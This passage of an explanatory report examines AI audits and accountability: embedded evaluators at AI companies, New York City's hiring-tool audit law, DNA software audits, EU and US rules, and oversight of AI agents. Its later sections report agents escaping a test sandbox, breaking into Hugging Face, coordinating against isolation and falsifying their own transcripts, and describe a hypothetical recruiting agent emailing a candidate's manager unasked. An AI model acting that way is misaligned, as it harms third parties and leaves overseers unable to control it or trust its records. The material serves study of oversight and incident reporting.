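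The experiment also didn't include anyone using the classifiers' predictions. An auditor can't see a recruiter's or judge's decisions in a model's hidden layers, so auditing those decisions requires outside-the-box access, mostly to records of what people did with the model's output.

In Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, white-box access to the company's software wouldn't supply the applicants' ages, which Workday says are missing from the plaintiffs' data. A fairness auditor in that position would probably do better to ask for the ages, the outcomes and each employer's settings than for the weights. An auditor who suspects the vendor of falsifying its answers could also use logs of real decisions to check whether the tool treated similar applicants the same way outside the audit.

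### Evaluators inside the companies

The developers of the most advanced models have recently begun to give outsiders access, though to look for dangers other than unfairness. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges, 2026). He compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then pledged to do the same, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

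Outsiders used to test mostly the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for embedding evaluators because some of the worst risks arise earlier, while a company is using a model internally. Many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, but its main example is strong. Tests of a finished model could not have caught the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

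Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving this kind of access to the non-profit evaluator METR. Six METR employees got company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

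A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Each has a separate task. METR, for example, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities, but only within that run.

The evaluators have published many of their terms. The table compares METR's work for a November report on Anthropic with two of the arrangements at OpenAI.

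| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Team or time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks, from early December |
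| Access | "Employee-like" | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models, including their unedited reasoning, and selected tests and records |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
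| What the evaluator can reveal about the limits | Whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether the findings depended on it | How the removals affect its conclusions | What access OpenAI refused, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions |

OpenAI has so far given less access than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than the pledge. Transluce will examine at least one internal model but can't publish what it finds. That restriction is awkward if, as Apollo argues, some of the worst risks arise from internal use.

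Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from one employee's misunderstanding, but it also makes candid remarks harder to use, and hearing them is one of the main benefits of working on site.

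### Whether embedded evaluators stay independent

Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the rules that apply to accountants.

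More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose conflicts of interest. They also say that AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or do other significant business with it, and that no payment should depend on the findings.

The letter doesn't forbid ordinary fees, and evaluators disagree about whether to accept them. Transluce isn't taking any money from OpenAI, which pays only for computing and provides equipment and a workspace. Apollo Research generally asks for the market rate and bars staff with a financial interest in a company from taking part in its evaluation, according to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025).

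OpenAI still has influence over Transluce, even though Transluce refuses payment. The people Transluce sends need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI decides whether they get any further access they request. Transluce can appeal to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The two organisations also intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

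Goodfire's position looks weaker still. The main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but that doesn't make it an audit that holds OpenAI to account.

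The best evidence on the other side is that METR has published a conclusion Anthropic probably didn't want. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning of such risks. This is only one case, from early in the relationship, but it shows that an evaluator with deep access can still disagree in public.

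It is harder to check whether METR was right. An earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review but removed nothing from it. METR saw far more for the assessment in the table, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Greater access can therefore leave readers with more to take on trust, because the auditor sees more that the company will want to keep secret.

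Members of the British parliament have already faced this problem. METR had found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The chair of the Commons business committee asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), refused to give the committee the full report or the missing information, but accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". If a few vetted people, chosen by neither Anthropic nor METR, could read the full report in confidence, they could check the work while most of the secrets stayed protected.

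## Do audits required by law make companies answer?

METR can examine Anthropic only on terms that Anthropic accepts, but a law can require a company to be audited. New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial software, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues. Since July 2023, the law has covered software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Researchers and state auditors have since checked what employers published and what the city did about those that published nothing.

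### What Local Law 144 requires

The employer or employment agency that uses the software, not the vendor, has to arrange the audit, because the city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere. Under this law, if Mobley had applied to Unum for a job in New York, any duty to audit the screening software would have been Unum's, not Workday's.

New York City's AI hiring law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, as set out in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), this can happen when an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means.

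This definition makes the law fairly easy to avoid. The law applies if an employer bases 40% of its decision on a tool's score, 30% on experience and 30% on a writing test. If the employer lowers the score's weight to 33% and raises the weight of experience to 37%, the law no longer applies, even though the employer uses the same software and may reject most of the same people.

An employer covered by the law has three duties:

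- **Audit.** It must hire an independent auditor every year, meaning one with no financial stake in the employer or the result. The employer still pays the fee, so this is a second-party audit.
- **Publication.** It must post a summary of the latest audit on its website.
- **Notice.** It must tell candidates that it uses the tool. They can ask for another kind of assessment, but the employer rarely has to offer one.

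The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The audit doesn't cover age or disability, so it wouldn't help with the age claim against Workday. Local Law 144 also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, although it may be breaking other laws against discrimination.

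The fine for ignoring these duties is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Rejected applicants can complain to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, but they can't sue under it.

### Why a missing audit proved nothing

Wright and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to search for audits and notices as a determined job applicant might. In autumn 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice, and 11 had posted both. Many of the 391 had no openings in the city at the time, but the rates were only slightly higher among the 267 that did, with 14 audits and 12 notices.

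Outsiders can't know whether the roughly 95% of employers for which the students found no audit were breaking the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have posted the audit somewhere the students didn't find. Wright and colleagues call this situation *null compliance*. Employers decide in private whether the law applies to them, and outsiders have no formal way to challenge the decision.

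The researchers also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers avoiding the tools, even though nobody was enforcing the law. Whether this helped applicants depends on how fairly recruiters made the decisions instead, which no law requires anyone to measure.

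The Cornell study began less than four months after the law took effect, and its sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates. A longer search had similar results. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, looked for every audit published by early November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. More than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report they cite. Not all such software scores people, so the rate of non-compliance is still unknown.

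Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected from audits employers had published, only nine were below 0.8. Either the tools were mostly fair by this measure, or employers with bad results kept them private. Auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues for a companion study gave some support to the second explanation. In their experience, many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below 0.8. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool.

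Employers may well save money by not publishing an audit. At $1,500 a day, the most an employer could pay for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would be useful evidence for the plaintiff. Burrows describes a federal attack on the legal protection against unequal results. If it succeeds, publishing an audit will be less risky for employers, but only because a bad result will matter less.

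### What the published numbers leave out

Many tools score candidates instead of accepting or rejecting them. For these tools, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates. Employers seldom interview half of the people who apply, so the share of a group that scores above the median can be very different from the share that gets an interview.

If 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and 50 of each score above the median, the published audit shows an impact ratio of 1, which means perfect equality. But if the employer then interviews only the 20 people with the highest scores, and 15 of them are men and five are women, women's chance of an interview is a third of men's.

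Missing data can also hide a gap, because applicants don't have to state their race or sex. In the invented example below, the tool advances some applicants who stated their sex and some who didn't.

| | Men advanced | Women advanced | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who stated their sex | 150 of 300 (50%) | 126 of 300 (42%) | 0.84 |
| Applicants who didn't | 110 of 200 (55%) | 70 of 200 (35%) | 0.64 |
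| Everyone | 260 of 500 (52%) | 196 of 500 (39%) | 0.75 |

The auditor can calculate only the top row, so the audit reports 0.84 when the real ratio is 0.75. After allowing for missing data like this, Gerchick and colleagues found that tools' ratios could often be below four-fifths. The missing applicants could equally have narrowed the gap, so this finding doesn't show that the ratios were below four-fifths.

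The city lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because small numbers make the ratio unreliable. In the Cornell study, 20% of the ratios were missing for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

The rules also let auditors exclude data from particular periods if they disclose the exclusion, and leave them to decide how to examine the software and interpret the evidence, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out. Auditors often have poor access, because the employer that hires them usually leases the tool and can't see its training data or inner workings either. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that they had trouble getting the data they needed. They also worried that the rules' loose wording would let bad actors pick favourable numbers.

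The city keeps no public collection of audits. Some employers replaced each year's audit with the next one at the same web address, so an outsider who hadn't saved a copy couldn't tell whether a tool had improved. None of the 13 different reports in the Cornell study explained its figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply for a job.

### How the city enforced the law

Employers had little reason to fear the department. In June 2025, its commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for this work (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She said it had not received a significant number of complaints and would continue to put education first.

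The low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers were obeying the law. Applicants often can't tell that a tool has scored them, and those who do complain may not get through. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

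The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations, on matters such as the auditor's independence, the methods and where the company had posted the results. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Because all 32 companies had published something, neither review could identify employers that had published nothing.

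Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller concluded that the department had this power but rarely used it. If so, the weak enforcement was at least partly the city's choice and not only a flaw in the law.

The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor whether audits are up to date, and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the Comptroller had found. It said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. The refusals seem more important than the promises, because they leave enforcement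 dependent on complaints, which was the part of the system that worked worst.

Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department in January 2026 under a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes early cases about hidden fees, delivery workers' pay and employment agencies, but none about hiring software. One employment agency accused of charging job seekers illegal fees had to pay more than $2.2 million in penalties, so the department can punish companies when it prioritizes a subject.

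AI is now a higher priority. In a speech before the City Council's first citywide hearing on AI in October, Levine laid out a strategy based on enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). By November the department had a bigger budget, more staff and a new research division, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) was advising companies to list the hiring tools they use. It is still unclear whether any of this will lead to fines under Local Law 144.

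### DNA software and the standard without a limit

New York's law sets a precise formula but no pass mark. The standard for auditing DNA software in criminal cases sets neither a formula nor a pass mark, and audits of this software can be incomplete even when nobody hides the results. Jin and colleagues found that forensic laboratories had mostly tested the software without the analyst who uses it. The study also examined what the laboratories did when the software failed.

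The software compares two explanations of a DNA sample, for example that it came from a suspect and two strangers or that it came from three strangers. It reports a *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much better the evidence fits one explanation than the other. The software becomes less reliable as samples get more complicated, so a laboratory is meant to use its audit to work out which kinds of sample it can safely analyse.

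Jin and colleagues read five audits, and none set such limits. In one, from New York City's laboratory, analysts underestimated the number of contributors in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and the software then missed some true contributors. The report still didn't rule out using the software on five-person mixtures. It said elsewhere that a trained analyst would notice and correct certain odd results, but the laboratory hadn't tested whether analysts do. The Maryland State Police reported false negative rates of up to 16% and said the software had performed "as expected", but they hadn't stated beforehand what they expected.

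The wording of the standard allows this. Laboratories must "address" accuracy and "consider" what happens when the analyst gets the number of contributors wrong. A laboratory can meet the first requirement by testing the software with the correct number, and the second by changing the number in a separate exercise and seeing how the output changes. It never has to measure how often the analyst's mistakes lead to wrong answers, which a defendant would want to know.

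These omissions matter because judges use the audits to decide whether to admit evidence. In two federal cases, courts excluded the software's results because the samples were outside the limits set by the laboratory's own audit. In another, the court counted compliance with the standard in favour of admitting the evidence. An audit that sets no limits can therefore only help the prosecution, because it gives the defendant no such grounds for challenging the results.

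Jin and colleagues interpreted the standard as permissively as they could to find out what it allows. Three of the audits were older than the standard, and only the Maryland audit was presented as compliant. Some of the audits might have failed under a stricter interpretation. But a judge who hears that an audit complies is unlikely to know which interpretation the laboratory used.

### European audits

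The EU's audit duty for large online platforms is stronger than New York's for employers. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Auditors can't have sold the company other services in the year before the audit, and can't audit it for more than ten years in a row.

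The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, which include assessing and reducing risks to fundamental rights. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless it is simply positive, the company has a month to say how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or justify not doing so. The company must publish the audit and its response within three months of receiving the report. It can remove confidential material from the public version, but regulators get the full version. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act.

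This follows Bovens's steps quite closely, since the company has to explain itself to a regulator that can punish it. But the company again chooses and pays the auditor, which is the weak point. The audits cover platforms, including the algorithms that recommend posts and videos, but not hiring software.

The EU's AI Act classes hiring software as high-risk, but the developer assesses its own product against the Act's requirements on data, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. Outside assessment is required mainly for certain biometric systems and for AI in products that already need it, such as many medical devices. Authorities can check the developer's internal audit by demanding its records, and they can impose fines. The duties for hiring tools were due to start in August 2026, but amendments agreed that year moved the date to December 2027.

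### The American measures of 2026

The new American audit duties mostly cover the safety of the most advanced models, not discrimination by tools in use. In July 2026 Illinois passed a law requiring annual independent audits of major frontier developers, Fox-Sowell (2026) reported in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*. The audits are mandatory, so a developer can't end them when it dislikes the results.

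In September, California passed two laws about AI auditors. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations to verify AI systems. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, due by January 2029, with standards for their independence and transparency. Rules like these could exclude auditors that companies hire for their leniency. But a register doesn't by itself require developers to hire anyone on it, and companies will have hired many auditors before it opens.

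The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments, which companies signed in September 2026 as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before the standards are settled, and one that misses the deadline will not have broken a law.

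States have been less willing to require bias audits. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026) describes two of them. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and required them to tell employees when they use AI, though the state has postponed the detailed rules. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, also requires notices instead of audits, but courts hearing a discrimination claim may consider whether the employer tested its tool for bias.

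Illinois thus bans discriminatory results but does not require anyone to measure them. New York City requires the measurement, but an employer can publish a discriminatory result without breaking that rule. The two rules would work better together, because an employer that published a ratio of 0.5 would have to defend it, and an applicant who suspected discrimination would have a number to start from.

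### How the audit duties compare

The table covers the audits whose rules are clearest. Illinois's new duty and the White House promises are too recent to judge in the same way.

| | Who triggers the audit | Who pays | Standard | Who sees the result | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York hiring tools | The employer, if it decides that the law applies | The employer | Impact ratios, with no pass mark | Anyone who can find the summary | Nothing under this law. Fines are for not auditing, publishing or giving notice. |
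| DNA software | The laboratory, before using the software on cases | Usually the laboratory | A professional standard with vague terms | Courts, and the public if the laboratory publishes | A judge may exclude the evidence |
| Large platforms in the EU | The law, every year | The platform | The duties in the Digital Services Act | Regulators in full, the public with redactions | A written response within a month, and possibly a fine |
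| High-risk hiring tools in the EU, from December 2027 | The developer, before sale | The developer | The AI Act's requirements | The developer, and authorities on request | The developer can't lawfully sell the tool, and may be fined |

Some of these duties seem stronger than others, partly because of how each law determines who must be audited. The EU publishes a list of the platforms that must be audited, so a missing audit is plainly a breach. In New York each employer decides for itself whether it needs an audit, so a missing one doesn't by itself show that the employer broke the law. Payment can't explain the difference, because the audited organisation pays in every case.

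The consequences of failing an audit matter just as much. Under Local Law 144, a bad result has the same legal effect as a good one, so an employer that audits honestly takes on risk for no reward. Platforms in the EU have to respond to a bad audit in writing, which at least gives regulators and journalists something to question.

Supporters of mandatory audits can fairly credit New York's law with some benefits. Without it, researchers would not have had the 116 audits they criticised, and some employers might not have thought about bias at all. The law also gave auditors work and experience that other places can use. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) draw on their own experience to advise other cities and states. Their company, Eticas, makes software for these audits, yet they call the law's tests a minimum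 and list problems with its metrics and the groups it covers.

Critics answer that a weak audit can be worse than none, because it makes a bad product look approved. When New York's law took effect, news reports said companies would have to prove that their software "isn't sexist or racist", but an impact ratio can't prove that. The risk may be greater for the new safety audits. An impact ratio is simple enough for an outsider to check, but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still very hard to design AI tests that measure what assessors want to measure, and that people disagree about which risks matter most.

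The evidence supports criticism of Local Law 144 more than criticism of audit laws in general, because most of what went wrong in New York could be fixed. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public collection that keeps old audits and uses a standard format. The city could also require every large employer to state whether it uses software to score candidates and how much weight it gives the score. An employer that didn't answer would then be breaking the law, and a single former recruiter could expose a false answer.

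## Who answers when an AI agent acts on its own?

Under Local Law 144, an auditor can check hiring software by counting its results. Auditing a recruiting agent that also sends emails requires reconstructing what the agent did, in what order and on whose instructions.

Suppose a recruiter at a hospital asks an agent to find five experienced accountants and "check their backgrounds" by Friday. On a networking site, the agent finds the profile of Priya, who hasn't applied for the job and has never heard of the agent. It emails her current manager for a reference. The manager assumes she is leaving and promotes somebody else.

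An impact ratio wouldn't reveal this harm, because the agent may have scored Priya fairly. A test of the underlying model might miss it too, because the agent couldn't have written to her manager without an email account, and probably wouldn't have if it had been told to contact nobody.

### Four parties and one email

At least four parties had some control over that email.

| Party | What it controlled | What it should have to explain |
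|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How it trained and tested the model | What its tests showed about vague instructions, and whether it told the companies building on the model |
| Agent builder | The agent's tools, standing instructions and default settings | Why the agent could email a stranger without anyone's approval |
| Hospital | Which accounts to connect, and whether to keep approvals switched on | Who was supposed to check the agent's work |
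| Recruiter | The request | What "check their backgrounds" meant, and whether they looked at what the agent did |

The problem of many hands is worse here than in Mobley's case. Workday's customers at least know that the software ranks applicants. Perhaps nobody listed in the table expected this email, and each party could say that its own part was reasonable.

The hospital seems the best place for Priya to start, because it let the agent write in its name. The hospital could then demand an explanation from the builder, and the builder could demand one from the developer. But that works only if each contract gives the customer a right to the records.

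Real products divide control in much the same way. HubSpot, which sells business software, lets customers build agents from templates, and the agents run on OpenAI's models. By default, customers must approve an agent's actions, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval. Staufer and colleagues point out that HubSpot can't anticipate every use and its customers can't inspect the model. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent is a simpler case. OpenAI supplies both the model and the agent and can see how people use them, so fewer companies could be to blame.

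### What agent developers disclose

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026, Staufer and colleagues examined what the public can learn about AI agents. They started with 95 candidates and kept 30. Each had to work with little supervision, use tools at least three times in a row without step-by-step instructions, and be able to change things, not just provide information about them. It also had to be a general-purpose product that the public could use without programming. Finally, either many users had to be searching for it, or its developer had to be valuable or prominent in the industry.

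Of the 30 agents, 12 were chat products, five worked mainly through a browser, and 13 automated business tasks. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 entries for each agent, using only public material and without testing the agents, and a colleague checked every entry. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to make corrections, but received substantive comments on only four agents.

Developers had published information for all but 227 of the 1,350 entries. More than half of these gaps, 135, were among the 240 safety entries. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety entries. Business agents did worst, with 66% of their safety entries blank, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. That is bad for someone like Priya, since a hospital would probably use a business agent.

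Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had safety evaluations of the agent itself. For the others, a customer would have to rely on tests of the underlying model, if the model's developer had published any. Those tests can't show what happens after a builder adds an email account and a set of instructions.

A company with a blank entry may still have done testing. Sellers of business software may give customers safety documents under contract, and some products will have changed since the index's cut-off date of 31 December 2025. But Priya isn't a customer, so she would have only public information.

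She might not even learn that an agent was involved. For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with AI. Companies that sell agents to businesses generally leave it to those businesses to tell people.

### Identifiers, logs and incident reports

In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues considered three ways to make agents easier to oversee: identifiers, activity logs and real-time monitoring. An *agent identifier* is a label attached to an agent's messages and web requests. If the email to Priya's manager had carried one, the manager could have seen that software wrote it and which organisation ran that software. An identifier helps a forum work out whom to question.

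Anyone can copy a plain label, so a digital signature is better. ChatGPT Agent signs each web request, and a website can check the signature against a key that OpenAI publishes. It was the only agent in the index to do this. The signature confirms which product sent the request, but it doesn't show who asked for it or why.

Six of the 30 agents did the opposite and presented themselves to websites as ordinary browsers. Companies have a commercial reason to do this, because websites can block agents they recognise. Amazon threatened legal action over Perplexity's Comet browser, complaining that it didn't identify itself as an agent. Perplexity has argued that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch pages for a user. But a human assistant who emailed Priya's manager would have signed the email, so the comparison may support giving agents access to pages, but not letting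 them send emails without identifying themselves.

An *activity log* records the instructions an agent received, the tools it used and the results. It supports the first two steps of accountability, because the company can use it to explain what happened and outsiders can use it to question that explanation. In Priya's case, a log would show whether the hospital's standing instructions called for references or the agent added that step. Ten agents in the index gave users a detailed record of each action. For many of the business agents, the researchers couldn't tell from public information whether anyone could monitor individual runs.

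Logs also have drawbacks. A complete one would contain private details about every candidate the agent looked up, and the company being questioned usually keeps the log.

*Real-time monitoring* could have stopped the email. Monitoring prevents harm but doesn't by itself make anyone accountable for it. However, an alert that staff ignored is strong evidence later.

Incident reports alert a forum to events it would otherwise not hear about. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) defines an incident as an event in which the use of an agent directly or indirectly causes harm. The cause might be the way developers built the system, a misread request, or something in the agent's surroundings, such as malicious instructions hidden in an email. Investigators need the logs to tell these causes apart. Aviation and healthcare also collect reports of near misses, which reveal patterns before anyone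 gets hurt.

None of these measures supplies a judgement or any consequences.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents, without some of the usual safeguards, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. They gained access to passwords and some internal data, and copied four private collections of code. According to OpenAI's technical report, this was an unintended by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the test.

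It would be hard to name a single agent responsible for the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other, and that roughly 700 of them took part in the attack.

OpenAI's report includes several facts that don't flatter the company. The table shows when OpenAI and Hugging Face noticed or disclosed something.

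| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarted its security tests |
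| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a breach |
| 19 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked the activity to the breach and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly |

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, and told the public a day later. But by then Hugging Face had disclosed the breach itself, and nearly two months had passed since the first sign of trouble listed in the table. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

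### The outside investigation

OpenAI also let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spend six days at its offices over three visits. They had planned to spend two days there, but OpenAI invited them back after they raised questions about the data and said it was incomplete. They took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000.

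The investigators worked from seven agreed questions, which covered the sequence of events, how the agents worked together, how they reasoned about joining the attack, and how they tampered with their own records. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded the agents' later activity on OpenAI's own systems, the earlier incidents, OpenAI's own inquiry and its planned repairs.

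The researchers read messages between agents and about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs but, as Goyal and colleagues point out, they couldn't send questions to the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR could describe the terms of the investigation, and it stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing apart from removals noted in the text.

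Under these terms, the investigators could explain in detail what the agents did after 7 July, but they had no mandate to ask why staff let the June test continue or why OpenAI restarted its tests two days after finding a compromised service. Software can't be held responsible for those decisions. In Bovens's framework, OpenAI supplied a lot of information and answered some questions, but the investigators weren't there to judge its conduct and couldn't impose consequences.

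METR also acknowledges that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting and negotiations over redactions. It stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

The evidence was also hard to assess. The transcripts were so long that the researchers left much of the reading to AI agents, which METR says are often unreliable. Basu (2026) reported in *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* that these tools sometimes missed evidence or were confidently wrong. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined, though only on a small scale. An activity log is much less useful if the agent can alter it. METR argued in October that companies should protect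 their monitoring tools as carefully as other security-critical systems.

### The reporting duty that didn't apply

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

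The Hugging Face break-in didn't trigger the duty. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) lists three kinds of incident: a security breach involving the model itself that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a loss of control that leads to death or injury. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The Future of Privacy Forum also lists models that deliberately evade their developer's safeguards, which is closer to what happened. However, Goyal and colleagues note that the law covers only behaviour outside an evaluation, and OpenAI was running one.

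*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, SB 53, called the gap a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

A broader definition wouldn't have made OpenAI disclose the break-in sooner, because the company went public well within 15 days of discovering it. It would have helped by requiring reports of the earlier warnings. If the law had covered near misses during tests, a report on the unauthorised internet access in May would have been due around 10 June, a month before the break-in. A report on the alert of 27 June would have been due on 12 July, when agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems. So it matters a lot which minor events a company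 can leave unreported, and whether 15 days is too long.

### Whether "deployed" is the right boundary

The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. No customer had used it, and the AI Agent Index, which covers only publicly available products, would have excluded it. A rule that applies only to deployed systems would not cover it either.

One reason to treat tests differently is that developers have to run a model without some of its safeguards to find out the worst it can do. OpenAI stresses that its products have protections the tested models lacked. If every odd test result counted as an incident, companies might test less or look less closely.

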